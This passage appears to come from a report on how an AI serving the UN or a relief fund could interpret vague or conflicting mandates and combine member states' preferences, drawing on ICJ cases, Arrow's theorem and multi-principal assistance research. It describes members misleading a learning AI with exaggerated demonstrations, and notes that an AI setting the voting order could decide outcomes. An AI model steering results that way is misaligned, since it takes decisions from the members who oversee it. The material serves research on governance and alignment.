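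An AI therefore cannot assume that the members meant one thing and expressed it badly. Bad drafting does happen, especially in late-night sessions, but the negotiating record usually helps show whether it did. If earlier drafts were more precise and delegates fought over them, the vagueness is probably deliberate. If so, the members never had a shared intention that the AI could find by studying the wording more closely.

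Mandates can also be too detailed. The UN Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) describes them as increasingly long and prescriptive. Resolutions of the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council averaged more than 3,000 words in 2024, nearly three times as long as 30 years earlier. A long mandate can still be vague, because delegations can add paragraphs instead of settling their differences. The Center on International Cooperation's *Walk the Talk* (2026) describes a facilitator trying to finalize a text while "every delegation wants its paragraph back".

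In the March 2026 resolution *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations*, members of the UN General Assembly promised to write clearer mandates. The resolution uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times, including in that promise.

### Broad and narrow readings

A broad reading of a mandate infers the powers needed to carry out the task. The leading case is *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), which arose after members of a Zionist militant group killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim compensation from a state. The Charter did not cover the point, but the Court held that the UN could make the claim, because it has powers that belong to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance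 of its duties".

Judge Green Hackworth accepted implied powers but would have derived them only from powers that the Charter expressly grants. If the relief fund's rules expressly allow it to make payments, Hackworth's test would add the power to check who receives the money. The majority's test might also let the fund negotiate with the territory's authorities over a road, if no truck can get in without their permission.

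The Court read the UN's powers even more broadly in *Certain Expenses* (1962). Several states, including the Soviet Union and France, had refused to pay for UN forces in Suez or the Congo. By nine votes to five, the judges found that the costs were expenses of the organisation. They presumed that an action is within the UN's powers if it is appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. The Soviet Union and France still did not pay, which shows that a broad reading can be legally correct and still leave a programme without money. In 1964 the Assembly held almost a whole session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether members with large arrears had lost their right to vote.

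The narrow approach limits a body to the field states created it for, a principle that lawyers call speciality. In 1993 WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would be illegal. In 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It reasoned that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that those effects are the same whether or not the weapons are legal. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly, which has a much wider field.

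These approaches overlap, since the 1996 opinion also accepts that organisations have implied powers. An AI can combine them by asking whether the task would fail without the power and whether the power lies within the body's field. For the relief fund, hiring trucks passes both tests, while announcing who governs the territory passes neither. Paying the territory's authorities is harder to classify, because it would help flood victims but might not be essential if an aid agency could do the same job.

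Even a power that passes both tests belongs to the organisation, and its AI does not automatically have it. The fund's authority to negotiate over a road, for example, does not by itself allow its software to do so.

### When two texts conflict

Suppose the fund's members decided in 2019 that no money may enter a disputed territory without an independent monitor, and in 2025 that flood victims must get help within 72 hours. The nearest monitor is five days away.

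Lawyers have three traditional rules for such conflicts:

- A text of higher rank prevails, so the treaty that created the fund beats a decision of its members, which beats a decision of one of their committees.
- A later text prevails over an earlier one of the same rank.
- A specific text prevails over a general one.

Rank does not help here, because the same organ adopted both decisions. The second rule favours the deadline. The third could support either decision, since the 2019 decision is more specific about place and the 2025 decision about time. Before using any of these rules, lawyers try to find a reading that lets both texts apply. For example, the fund could send tents within 72 hours and money once the monitor arrives. An AI could be good at finding such solutions. If it finds none and must use a rule, it should name the rule, because another one might have given the opposite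 answer.

The rules of interpretation were developed for laws and treaties. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the International Court of Justice noted that Security Council resolutions are produced through a different process. Interpreting one may require looking at what members said when they adopted it, other resolutions on the subject and later practice. Delegates know this, and some explain their votes partly to put their own reading on the record. An AI that tallied these statements would give more weight to the delegations that speak the most.

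The second rule needs particular care at the UN. Under the March 2026 resolution, a mandate stays valid until staff have fully carried it out or it expires, unless the members decide to replace, retire or otherwise change it. So an AI should not treat an old mandate as cancelled just because a newer one covers the same subject. The two may also be nearly identical. According to the UN Secretary-General, more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects since 2010 have been very or extremely similar to their predecessors, though a small change can matter a great deal in practice.

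### Forty thousand mandates

The three organs and their subsidiary bodies have issued mandates through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946. The Secretariat's budget documents cite nearly 4,000 of these, which the Secretary-General's report treats as active. More than 85 per cent of the active ones have no instructions on when to review or end them. About 50 of the citations are to mandates that look dormant, including the Millennium Development Goals, which had a target date of 2015.

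Members have been trying to reduce the number of mandates since 1954. In the last major attempt, in 2006, they reviewed mandates one by one and achieved little. Secretary-General António Guterres tried a different approach in July 2025 under UN80, a reform programme timed for the organisation's 80th anniversary. His report proposed changes in how members create, deliver and review mandates, but did not judge the merits of any of them. The proposals included AI tools to summarise information for delegates and flag possible duplication in draft texts.

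The Assembly adopted its resolution on 31 March 2026 by 168 votes to 4, after Russia requested a vote. Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua joined Russia in voting against, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Under the resolution, decisions on mandates are "the exclusive prerogative of Member States". The Secretary-General has until the end of December 2026 to identify mandates that are "inactive, duplicative or fully implemented" and present them to members for consideration.

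The resolution mentions AI only once, in a paragraph on digital tools to support members' decisions. Any of these tools that use AI must have "appropriate safeguards and effective human oversight". The paragraph on the December list does not mention AI, so the UN General Assembly has neither told the Secretary-General to use it for the list nor forbidden it. According to UN Transcripts, Under-Secretary-General Guy Ryder told the members' working group in June 2026 that staff would use data analytics "with appropriate human review" to link past resolutions with budgets and activities. He did not say whether the analytics would include a language model.

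Software is attractive because 4,000 mandates make about eight million pairs to compare. But if a program wrongly flagged only one pair in 10,000, it would produce about 800 false alarms. A reviewer who saw only the flagged pairs would also never learn which pairs the program had missed.

### Why "duplicative" is a political word

Software can measure how similar two texts are, but whether the second is redundant depends on what members want from it. Two bodies may request reports on the same subject because nobody checked for duplication, or because one group of states does not trust the first body. The Secretary-General's report accepts that overlap can be useful when members intend it.

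Delegates at the June meeting all wanted objective criteria, but they had different mandates in mind. The European Union suggested starting with international days, years and anniversaries. Russia suggested human rights mandates, where it thought duplication was fairly widespread. It also warned against a mechanical approach and a checklist that gives a "false impression of objectivity". Algeria argued that some overlap is justified because it brings in different perspectives. When Ryder mentioned combining reports on construction projects, Russia asked that one construction mandate stay separate. A co-chair explained that, as she understood it, Ryder had meant combining only the reports.

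"Inactive" is no easier to apply. A mandate may be inactive because it is obsolete, because nobody paid for it, or because a member has blocked it. The least developed countries told the working group that mandates inactive for lack of money should be funded rather than retired. Some mandates are also exempt from the review, including those on "ongoing political situations which have implications for international peace and security", unless members agree otherwise. An AI would have to interpret that phrase before it could sort the mandates, and Russia wants members to agree on what it means first.

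In August 2026 the working group's co-chairs proposed three main criteria: whether a mandate has met its objectives, what impact it has had and how well it fits with related mandates. *Progress Report by the Co-Chairs of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (Brattested and Wallace, 2026) presents the criteria to the Assembly as guidance, with no single one meant to decide what happens to a mandate. Members had not yet discussed the proposal together.

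The AI could report that two mandates require reports on the same subject, to different bodies, in the same year, and give the cost of each. Members could then decide for themselves whether the mandates are duplicates. They also need a way to see the pairs the AI left out, since they are unlikely to debate a mandate that isn't listed. In a submission published by ISHR (2026), a human rights organisation, NGOs asked for the new databases and tools to be open to the public, as the UN's registry of mandates already is. That would give more people a chance to spot omissions.

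### The Congo, 1960 and 1961

Members can fix a badly drafted mandate if they have time and broadly agree, but in the Congo they had neither time nor agreement. In July 1960 the Security Council gave Hammarskjöld a mandate to help the new government until its own forces could cope. But the province of Katanga had just declared independence, and the text did not settle whether UN troops could help end the secession.

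On 9 August the Council declared that the troops had to enter Katanga but must not influence the outcome of any internal conflict. Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba wanted the UN to help his government retake the province, but Hammarskjöld read the text as forbidding this. He published his reading, Lumumba rejected it, and the Council met on 21 August without voting to confirm or correct it.

Hammarskjöld's procedure was a good one, and an AI's designers could copy it. He chose a reading of the mandate, gave his reasons in public and took the dispute back to the Council while it could still overrule him. But the fact that the Council didn't correct him was weak evidence that it agreed, because a divided Council could not easily have adopted a correction.

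The next crisis left less time. On 5 September, President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba, who then declared Kasavubu dismissed. Andrew Cordier, the UN's acting representative, feared a civil war, so he closed the airports to all but UN flights and shut the capital's radio station. These measures applied equally to both men but hurt Lumumba more, because he could not fly in loyal troops or broadcast, while Kasavubu could use the radio station in Brazzaville, across the river.

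Freezing every payment while members argue could hurt some people more than others, even though it might also look neutral. Before recommending a freeze, the relief fund's AI should work out who would lose most and include that in its advice.

After a Soviet veto on 17 September, an emergency session of the Assembly took up the question and within days asked Hammarskjöld to continue his efforts. The Council authorised force as a last resort to prevent civil war only in February 1961, after Lumumba's murder. Until then, Hammarskjöld had carried on for months under a mandate whose meaning the Council's members disputed. He could do this partly because he was a known person who had to defend his decisions before the Council, which an AI cannot do in his place.

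### Are the sanctions on Iran in force?

The UN Secretariat has faced a starker contradiction since September 2025. Three permanent members of the Security Council say UN sanctions on Iran are back in force, and the other two say the sanctions no longer exist.

The Council lifted its earlier sanctions in 2015, when it endorsed an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. It also created a "snapback" procedure, under which the sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by blocking that vote.

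The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after it had left the agreement. Most Council members wrote back that it no longer had the right to do so. Secretary-General Guterres wrote to the Council that he would not proceed "as if no such uncertainty exists", according to CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington*. According to the catalogue summary of his *Letter dated 19 September 2020 from the Secretary-General*, the Secretariat stood ready to help if the Council directed it to. Guterres cited the majority's letters as a reason to wait and did not claim that they gave him authority to act.

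On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran. The Council failed to adopt a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. The Secretariat said they returned on 27 September, and it put the sanctions committee's website and the list of sanctioned people and companies back online (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

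Iran's mission to the UN protested the next day. In its *Letter dated 28 September 2025* (2025), it argued that nothing in the 2015 resolution allowed the Secretariat to declare that sanctions had returned or to notify states. It contrasted this with the Secretariat's restraint in 2020 and accused it of breaching Article 100, which protects the staff's independence. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argued jointly for China, Iran and Russia that the three European states had no right to trigger the snapback because they had broken their own commitments and skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. On this view, the whole 2015 resolution expired on 18 October.

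The charge under Article 100 is weak, because agreeing with some members is different from taking instructions from them. Iran's point about the missing mandate is stronger, but the Secretariat had no neutral option, because keeping the list offline would have put the Russian and Chinese reading into practice. The case also differed from 2020 in that the three European states had never left the agreement. That supports the Secretariat's choice, though it still rested on a legal judgement that two permanent members reject.

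The dispute has since spread to routine work. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) says that by March 2026 the sanctions committee had no agreed chair, and China and Russia had blocked its draft report. Yet the committee had considered nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none. Each time, China and Russia wrote to repeat that they did not recognise the committee. At a Council meeting in June, Russia called the Secretariat leadership's position "erroneous and unlawful", and Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions for the time being. By September the expert panel still had no members, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later, Russia and China ended the panel's mandate with a veto, against 11 votes in favour, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security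 Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

An AI that searched the files for a precedent in September 2025 would have found the 2020 letter, which concerned the same resolution, procedure and country. It might well have recommended waiting again. The difference was who had triggered the procedure, which a search for similar texts could easily miss.

If a delegate now asks a UN assistant whether the sanctions are in force, it should say that the Secretariat treats them as back in force since 27 September 2025 and that China, Russia and Iran reject this. It should give the Chinese and French delegates the same answer. If the assistant screens payments for the Secretariat, it should apply the Secretariat's position until someone with authority changes it, rather than decide the legal dispute again for every invoice.

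### When to ask

Asking for clarification takes time and may bring no answer, but a rough calculation shows when it is worthwhile. Suppose the relief fund's AI is 80 per cent sure that the broad reading of "as appropriate" is right. In arbitrary units, paying gains 10 if that reading is right and loses 50 if it is wrong. Asking the members loses 1, and holding back gains or loses nothing.

On average, paying now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. If the members always answer, asking first and paying only if they say yes is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so asking is best. With these stakes, paying now is better than holding back only if the AI is more than 83 per cent sure, and better than asking only if it is more than 98 per cent sure.

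If the members are deadlocked and answer only one time in ten, asking is worth 0.1 × 8 − 1 = −0.2, and the AI does best to hold back. The chance of an answer has to exceed one in eight before the question is worth its cost. Changing the stakes changes the result again:

| Situation | Pay now | Ask, and pay only after a yes | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members always answer | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| Members answer one time in ten | −2 | −0.2 | 0 |
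| Same deadlock, but a correct payment is worth 20 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Same deadlock, but a wrong payment costs only 5 | 7 | −0.2 | 0 |

The third row represents an emergency, in which help is worth more, and the fourth an act that the fund can mostly undo. Both favour acting under deadlock. But these results depend on the numbers, which members would not agree on. The ten governments in favour might put the cost of a wrong payment at 5, while the four opposed might put it at 500, which would make paying now worth −92. The AI should not choose between these figures on its own. The head of the secretariat could set them for routine matters, and the members for sensitive ones.

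The 80 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. If members left the phrase vague on purpose, it had no agreed meaning, so the figure can only be a forecast of how the members, a court or the fund's lawyers would rule. If it is a forecast of the members' votes, the AI is again inferring a majority, with all the problems that involves.

A fixed rule for deadlock would also change how members behave, because it would give some of them a reason to keep the organ from answering. Members content with inaction would have this reason if the AI always held back, and those who favoured the broad reading would have it if the AI always acted.

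The AI rarely has to take a question about its mandate to the full membership. It can first ask the staff member who assigned the task, then the legal office and the head of the secretariat, who will nearly always answer. The secretariat follows their answers unless the members overrule them.

### Acts that cannot wait or be undone

A flood is urgent, and both paying and waiting can have irreversible results, since the fund may never recover a payment and people may die of exposure. Splitting the action into steps often helps. The AI can draft the contracts, check the aid agency's account and ask staff to move tents to the edge of the disputed territory. If the head or the members then adopt the narrow reading, the tents can go to another flooded district. A $5 million transfer to the territory's authorities can't be redirected like this, so the AI should wait for explicit approval even if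 it is 95 per cent sure.

Members can also settle the mandate's meaning before an emergency. In 2024, OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, released $3.4 million to responders in Nepal six minutes after verified flood warnings, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*. Money can move that fast if officials have agreed beforehand on what counts as a warning and who gets paid. The relief fund's members could likewise specify the flood level that triggers payment, the size of the first payment, which agencies may receive it, and whether disputed territories count. The last point would be the hardest to agree on, and if members left it out, the AI would still have to ask them.

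## Whether members' preferences can be combined into one instruction

An AI can ask members what they want, but fifteen clear answers may still not add up to one instruction. Suppose the relief fund has $6 million for a district that nobody disputes and must choose one plan for it. Plan A buys shelters, plan B supplies clean water and plan C repairs roads. The members form three blocs of five:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
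|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter bloc | A (shelter) | B (water) | C (roads) |
| Water bloc | B (water) | C (roads) | A (shelter) |
| Roads bloc | C (roads) | A (shelter) | B (water) |

The shelter and roads blocs both prefer shelter to water, so shelter beats water by ten votes to five. Water beats roads and roads beat shelter by the same margin. Every government's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. May's theorem, which supports simple majority rule for two options, doesn't apply to three. Whichever plan the AI chose, ten members would prefer one of the others.

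Condorcet described this problem in 1785, in the same work as his result about competent voters. The fund could prevent the cycle by requiring eleven votes. Each member can support at most two of the three links in the cycle, so fifteen members supply at most 30 votes, and three majorities of eleven would need 33. But under that threshold no plan could beat any other. With four plans, the fund would need a threshold of twelve to prevent a cycle.

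### The order of the votes

A chair might put the plans to the vote in pairs, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining plan. If the first vote is between shelter and water, shelter wins and then loses to roads. If it is between water and roads, water wins and then loses to shelter. If it is between roads and shelter, roads win and then lose to water. The plan introduced last always wins, so an AI that draws up the agenda can choose the result even if it drafts none of the plans.

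Delegates who foresee this may vote differently, but the order still matters. Suppose they vote first between shelter and water, then between the winner and roads. The shelter bloc likes roads least and knows that shelter would lose to roads in the second round, so it votes for water in the first. Water wins that round and then beats roads by ten to five. With another order, delegates using the same foresight would choose a different winner.

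Dividing the work between committees has a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes the economist Charles Plott's work on choices made in stages. If one committee of the fund compares shelter with water, another compares water with roads, and the full membership then chooses between their winners, the result is shelter. If the first committee compares shelter with roads instead, the result is water.

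An AI should therefore follow the voting order in the body's rules, if they set one. The UN General Assembly votes on competing proposals in order of submission, unless it decides otherwise. That rule can favour an early proposal, because the Assembly may decide not to vote on the rest after adopting one. If the rules leave the order open, the AI can show the chair and every member how each plan would do in a vote against each of the others, so that they can see the cycle before anyone chooses an order.

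Cycles may not be common. If three blocs each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or one in 18. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the risk grows with the number of voters and options if all rankings are equally likely, but that even small departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer. An AI that writes dozens of alternative drafts creates many more opportunities for a cycle.

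### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some cleverer formula than pairwise voting could turn any fifteen rankings into a sensible collective ranking. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no formula can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for any rankings the members might have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every member prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
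4. No member is a dictator, whose every preference the collective ranking must share.
5. The collective order of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

Pairwise majority voting fails the second condition. Many familiar rules fail the fifth, including the Borda count. With three options, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so a change in how members rank roads can reverse the order of shelter and water. In the relief fund's cycle, the three plans tie with 15 points each.

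The philosopher Allan Gibbard loosened the second condition so that A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. The only rules that then meet the other conditions give every member of some group a veto. If that group is the whole membership, as when the relief fund seeks consensus, the three plans all tie because at least one member objects to each switch between plans. This avoids a cycle but leaves the fund without a decision.

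Arrow's theorem shows that no formula an AI could use for every dispute can meet all five conditions. Members can still choose a rule that gives up one of them, and can do so before they know which plans will be proposed. The AI therefore has a reason to follow the rule its members adopted, even if it can identify a flaw in that rule, because any rule it substituted would also have a flaw.

Members can also give the AI more information than a ranking. In a 2012 interview, Arrow pointed out that voters could sort options into classes such as "good" and "bad", and that his theorem does not cover this. Suppose the option with the highest middle grade wins. Water gets "excellent" from the water bloc, "good" from the shelter bloc and "poor" from the roads bloc, so its middle grade is "good". If shelter and roads each have a middle grade of "acceptable", water wins, although ten members prefer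 shelter to water.

Grading plans gets around the difficulty of combining members' preferences only if members mean roughly the same thing by each grade. One foreign ministry may call a plan "acceptable" when it strongly supports it, while another may use the word for a plan it has merely given up opposing. An AI that converts these judgements to a common scale would be making a choice that could decide the outcome.

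### Options on one line

Cycles disappear if members' options lie on a single scale and each member likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. Suppose members have settled on water and differ only about the sum, with one government wanting to spend $1 million, the next $2 million, and so on up to $15 million. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option by simple majority. The median here is $8 million, which wins because the eight members who want that much or less prefer it to any larger sum, and the eight who want that much or more prefer it to any smaller one.

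The relief fund's ten-vote rule weakens this result. If the fund already spends any amount from $6 million to $10 million, at most nine members want more and at most nine want less, so neither group has the votes to change it. If the rules don't specify a default and an AI fills in last year's $6 million, the AI may have settled the budget.

The three plans for the district can't be arranged on a line so that each bloc prefers the plans nearer its own position. If they could, the middle plan would be no bloc's last choice, but in the table every plan comes last for some bloc. Morreau (2025) makes the same point about Condorcet's original example in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

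Discussion may help members see a dispute in the same terms. Experiments with deliberative polls, which ask people for their preferences before and after group discussion, offer some evidence that talking makes preferences easier to arrange along a single dimension. An AI mediator could encourage this by asking members what they are comparing, such as cost or speed. But it should not reduce a dispute to one dimension when more are involved. A payment to the disputed territory involves both a sum and a claim to land, and with two such dimensions there is usually no position that a majority prefers to every other.

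### Agreeing on the reasons but not on the payment

A chair may try to simplify a dispute by splitting it into separate questions. This can create a contradiction of its own, which lawyers first noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose the relief fund may pay only if a territory is eligible and its need is urgent. The blocs now divide differently:

| Members | Eligible? | Urgent? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
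| First five | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second five | Yes | No | No |
| Third five | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 10–5 | Yes, 10–5 | No, 5–10 |

Ten members accept each condition, but only five accept both. The fund would pay if members voted on each condition and the results decided the payment, but not if they voted on the payment itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Philosophers call the conflict between them the discursive dilemma.

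Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent set of opinions, treat all members alike, decide each question by the same method from the opinions on that question alone, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. An AI therefore cannot take the majority view on each point and assume that the results will be consistent.

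Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, considers both procedures unsatisfactory and adapts a method that AI researchers developed for merging databases, which excludes inconsistent results from the start. One version chooses the consistent set of answers that differs least from the members' own. In the relief fund's case, the answers of the first five members, the second five and the third five tie, because each set differs from all the members' answers by 20 in total. The fund would pay under one of the tied results but not under the other two.

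The AI still has to know which procedure to follow. If the members' rules make payment automatic once they find a territory eligible and its need urgent, those two findings are enough. If the rules require a separate vote on payment, that vote decides. If the rules don't cover this, the AI should ask which procedure to use before it counts opinions on the conditions or the payment, because afterwards the members will know which procedure favours them. A summary that reported ten votes for eligibility and ten for urgency would be accurate but misleading unless it added that only five members supported payment.

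### Adding up what members gain

Engineers often avoid voting by giving a machine a number to maximise. For an AI with several principals, this number is usually a weighted sum of their utilities, where a utility measures how good an outcome is for one of them. The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for using a weighted sum in 1955. His argument assumes that the members and the AI all choose the option with the highest expected utility, and that they agree on the probability of each outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. If the AI is also indifferent between two options whenever every member is, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

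Roughly, the AI's utility can depend only on the members' utilities, since nothing else may break a tie between options that every member values equally. Under expected utility, the AI must also value an even gamble between two options exactly halfway between them, as each member does. A weighted sum of the members' utilities has this property, but their product, for example, does not.

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and in an intergovernmental body the weights are much of what members disagree about. Suppose the AI estimates the following utilities for one member of each bloc:

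| | Shelter | Water | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter bloc | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Water bloc | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Roads bloc | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 16 | 17 | 14 |
| Sum if the shelter bloc counts double | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| Sum if the roads bloc counts double | 22 | 17 | 24 |

Any of the three plans can win. Measuring the roads bloc's utilities from 0 to 20 has the same effect as counting the bloc double, but it would not change what the bloc would choose. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen later proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers something does not avoid an impossibility result unless the strength of preferences can be compared between people.

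Comparing states is harder still, because a government's enthusiasm may reflect an election, a minister's interest or the needs of its whole population. Giving every state the same scale from 0 to 10 would treat a government that hardly cares the same as one whose villages are under water. Weighting members by their stakes instead maximises total utility if the stakes are known, but somebody has to measure them.

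Limits on harm can protect members who would do badly if the AI simply maximised total utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives ways to train AI that maximise total utility while keeping the harm to individuals or groups within set bounds. It assumes that each member's utility is a simple sum over fixed features of the outcome, such as the shares of a budget. If the relief fund could divide its money and utilities rose in proportion, it might guarantee every bloc a utility of at least 3. The best split would then be half for shelter and half for water, which gives the blocs 8.5, 5 and 3. The total is 16.5, only slightly below the 17 for water alone, but the guarantee still depends on figures that members would dispute.

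### When members exaggerate

Members can misreport a ranking as easily as they can exaggerate in a letter. Suppose eight members rank the plans shelter, water, roads, and seven rank them water, shelter, roads. Under the Borda count, shelter wins by 23 points to 22. If the seven pretend that shelter is their last choice, water wins by 22 to 16. If the eight retaliate by putting water last, shelter wins again with 16 points, but roads, which every member actually ranks last, get 15 and water gets 14.

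In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if voters may have any rankings and at least three outcomes are possible, every rule that involves neither a dictator nor chance sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. Engineers therefore cannot give an AI a rule that avoids this under those conditions. But the theorem does not imply that members will often lie, or that they will know enough about the others' reports to gain from lying.

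Some narrower questions can be settled without giving members a reason to misstate what they want. Suppose each member only has to name a sum, and likes other sums less the further they are above or below the one it prefers. If the AI takes the median, no member can gain by exaggerating. In the earlier example, the government that wants $15 million could ask for $150 million and the median would stay at $8 million, while the average would rise from $8 million to $17 million.

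Members still have an incentive to mislead an AI that learns from what they do instead of what they say. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. It shows that when people care little about their own demonstrations compared with what the robot does later, Gibbard's result applies, so any deterministic method that never rewards misleading behaviour must either limit the robot to two outcomes or let one person decide.

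In an experiment, two simulated people each showed a robot a route through a small grid, and a standard algorithm inferred a single set of goals from both routes. The second person did best with an honest route if the first had similar goals, but gained from a misleading one if the first wanted something quite different. A misleading route exaggerates how much the person likes or dislikes something. A follow-up in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer can find the best misleading route quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection against such manipulation.

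Both papers find that people give more honest demonstrations when those demonstrations have real consequences for them. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of preferences that left room for manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when each person's own choice mattered to them as much as the robot's. For the relief fund, this suggests that a government's spending on its own relief work is better evidence of its priorities than a letter. However, only a rich government can spend millions to make a point, so an AI that learned from spending could give richer governments more influence.

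Even when people act honestly, their behaviour may reveal too little about their preferences. A robot that serves one person only needs to find that person's favourite option, but a robot that serves several people may also need to know their second choices, because the best compromise could be a plan that nobody ranks first.

### Members who expect different things

Harsanyi's argument assumes that members agree on the probabilities, which governments often don't. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when members disagree on them, a fixed weighted sum can leave every member worse off, by its own estimate, than another policy would. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

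If the robot splits the cake, each person gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. No fixed weights could produce it, because the robot has to favour a different person depending on the colour it sees.

The general rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what the AI then observes. Suppose two governments start with equal weights, and one gives an 80 per cent chance that aid will reach a town within a week while the other gives 20 per cent. If the aid arrives, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. If it does not, the weights are reversed. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for another, with each member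 judging by its own beliefs. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell proved that a policy for two principals is Pareto optimal only if its weights shift in this way, and they observed the shift in a simple simulated agent.

The weights can change quickly. If the first government is right twice more with the same 80 per cent forecast, while the other stays at 20 per cent, the first government's weight rises to 0.94 and then to 0.98. Few states would remain in an organisation that had almost stopped counting their interests because of three forecasts. Critch and Russell recognise that members must still be willing to honour the agreement after they have lost the bet. Critch and Russell also assume that all members know one another's beliefs and still disagree.

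A deeper objection is that such an agreement may rest on somebody's mistake. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and their standard example is two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. The cake example has the same problem, because no single forecast makes the bet better for both Alice and Bob than splitting the cake. For both to expect more than 20 from the bet, red and green would each need a probability above two-thirds, which is impossible.

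Members might also try to make their own forecasts come true. A government that predicted the trucks would fail to arrive could close a road to gain more weight in the fund's decisions. Forecasting well also doesn't give a government a greater claim to decide what the fund should value. When the AI estimates whether a road will stay open, it can give more credence to a government with a good forecasting record without changing the voting power the rules give that government.

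The result is useful because it shows that members can agree on a conditional decision. Suppose the ten supporters of the flood payment expect an aid agency to deliver the tents safely, and the four objectors expect an armed group to seize them. The fund could adopt a text that releases $500,000 first, then releases the remainder if a monitor confirms delivery and cancels it if not. Both sides might accept this because each expects its own prediction to come true. The AI would carry out the condition as written, without changing any member's weight.

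### The voting rule inside a language model

Training a language model already involves combining people's preferences, before a secretariat starts using it. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited comparisons and full freedom to score each answer separately, the standard method ranks answers as the Borda count would. If developers first replace the comparisons for each pair with the majority's preference, the method instead ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

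Neither rule can pick a winner from the relief fund's cycle. Each plan gets the same Borda score and wins one contest, so the reward model would score all three alike. Training would then not change how often the model recommends each plan relative to the others. A model that recommended shelter 60 per cent of the time before training would keep doing so, though that figure has nothing to do with the members' preferences.

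Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose eight members prefer a shelter plan and seven prefer a water plan, so shelter wins. Someone then adds a slightly worse version of the water plan, which all fifteen rank just below the original. Water now beats shelter by 22 points to 16, even though no member has changed their opinion of either plan. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so this matters for training as well as for meetings. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a formal test, which requires that adding a near-copy barely affect the scores of unrelated answers.

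Member states usually do not make the comparisons used to train the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining their preferences, rather than following society's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that better measurement will not remove disagreement among people, so developers have to choose a way of combining views and defend it.

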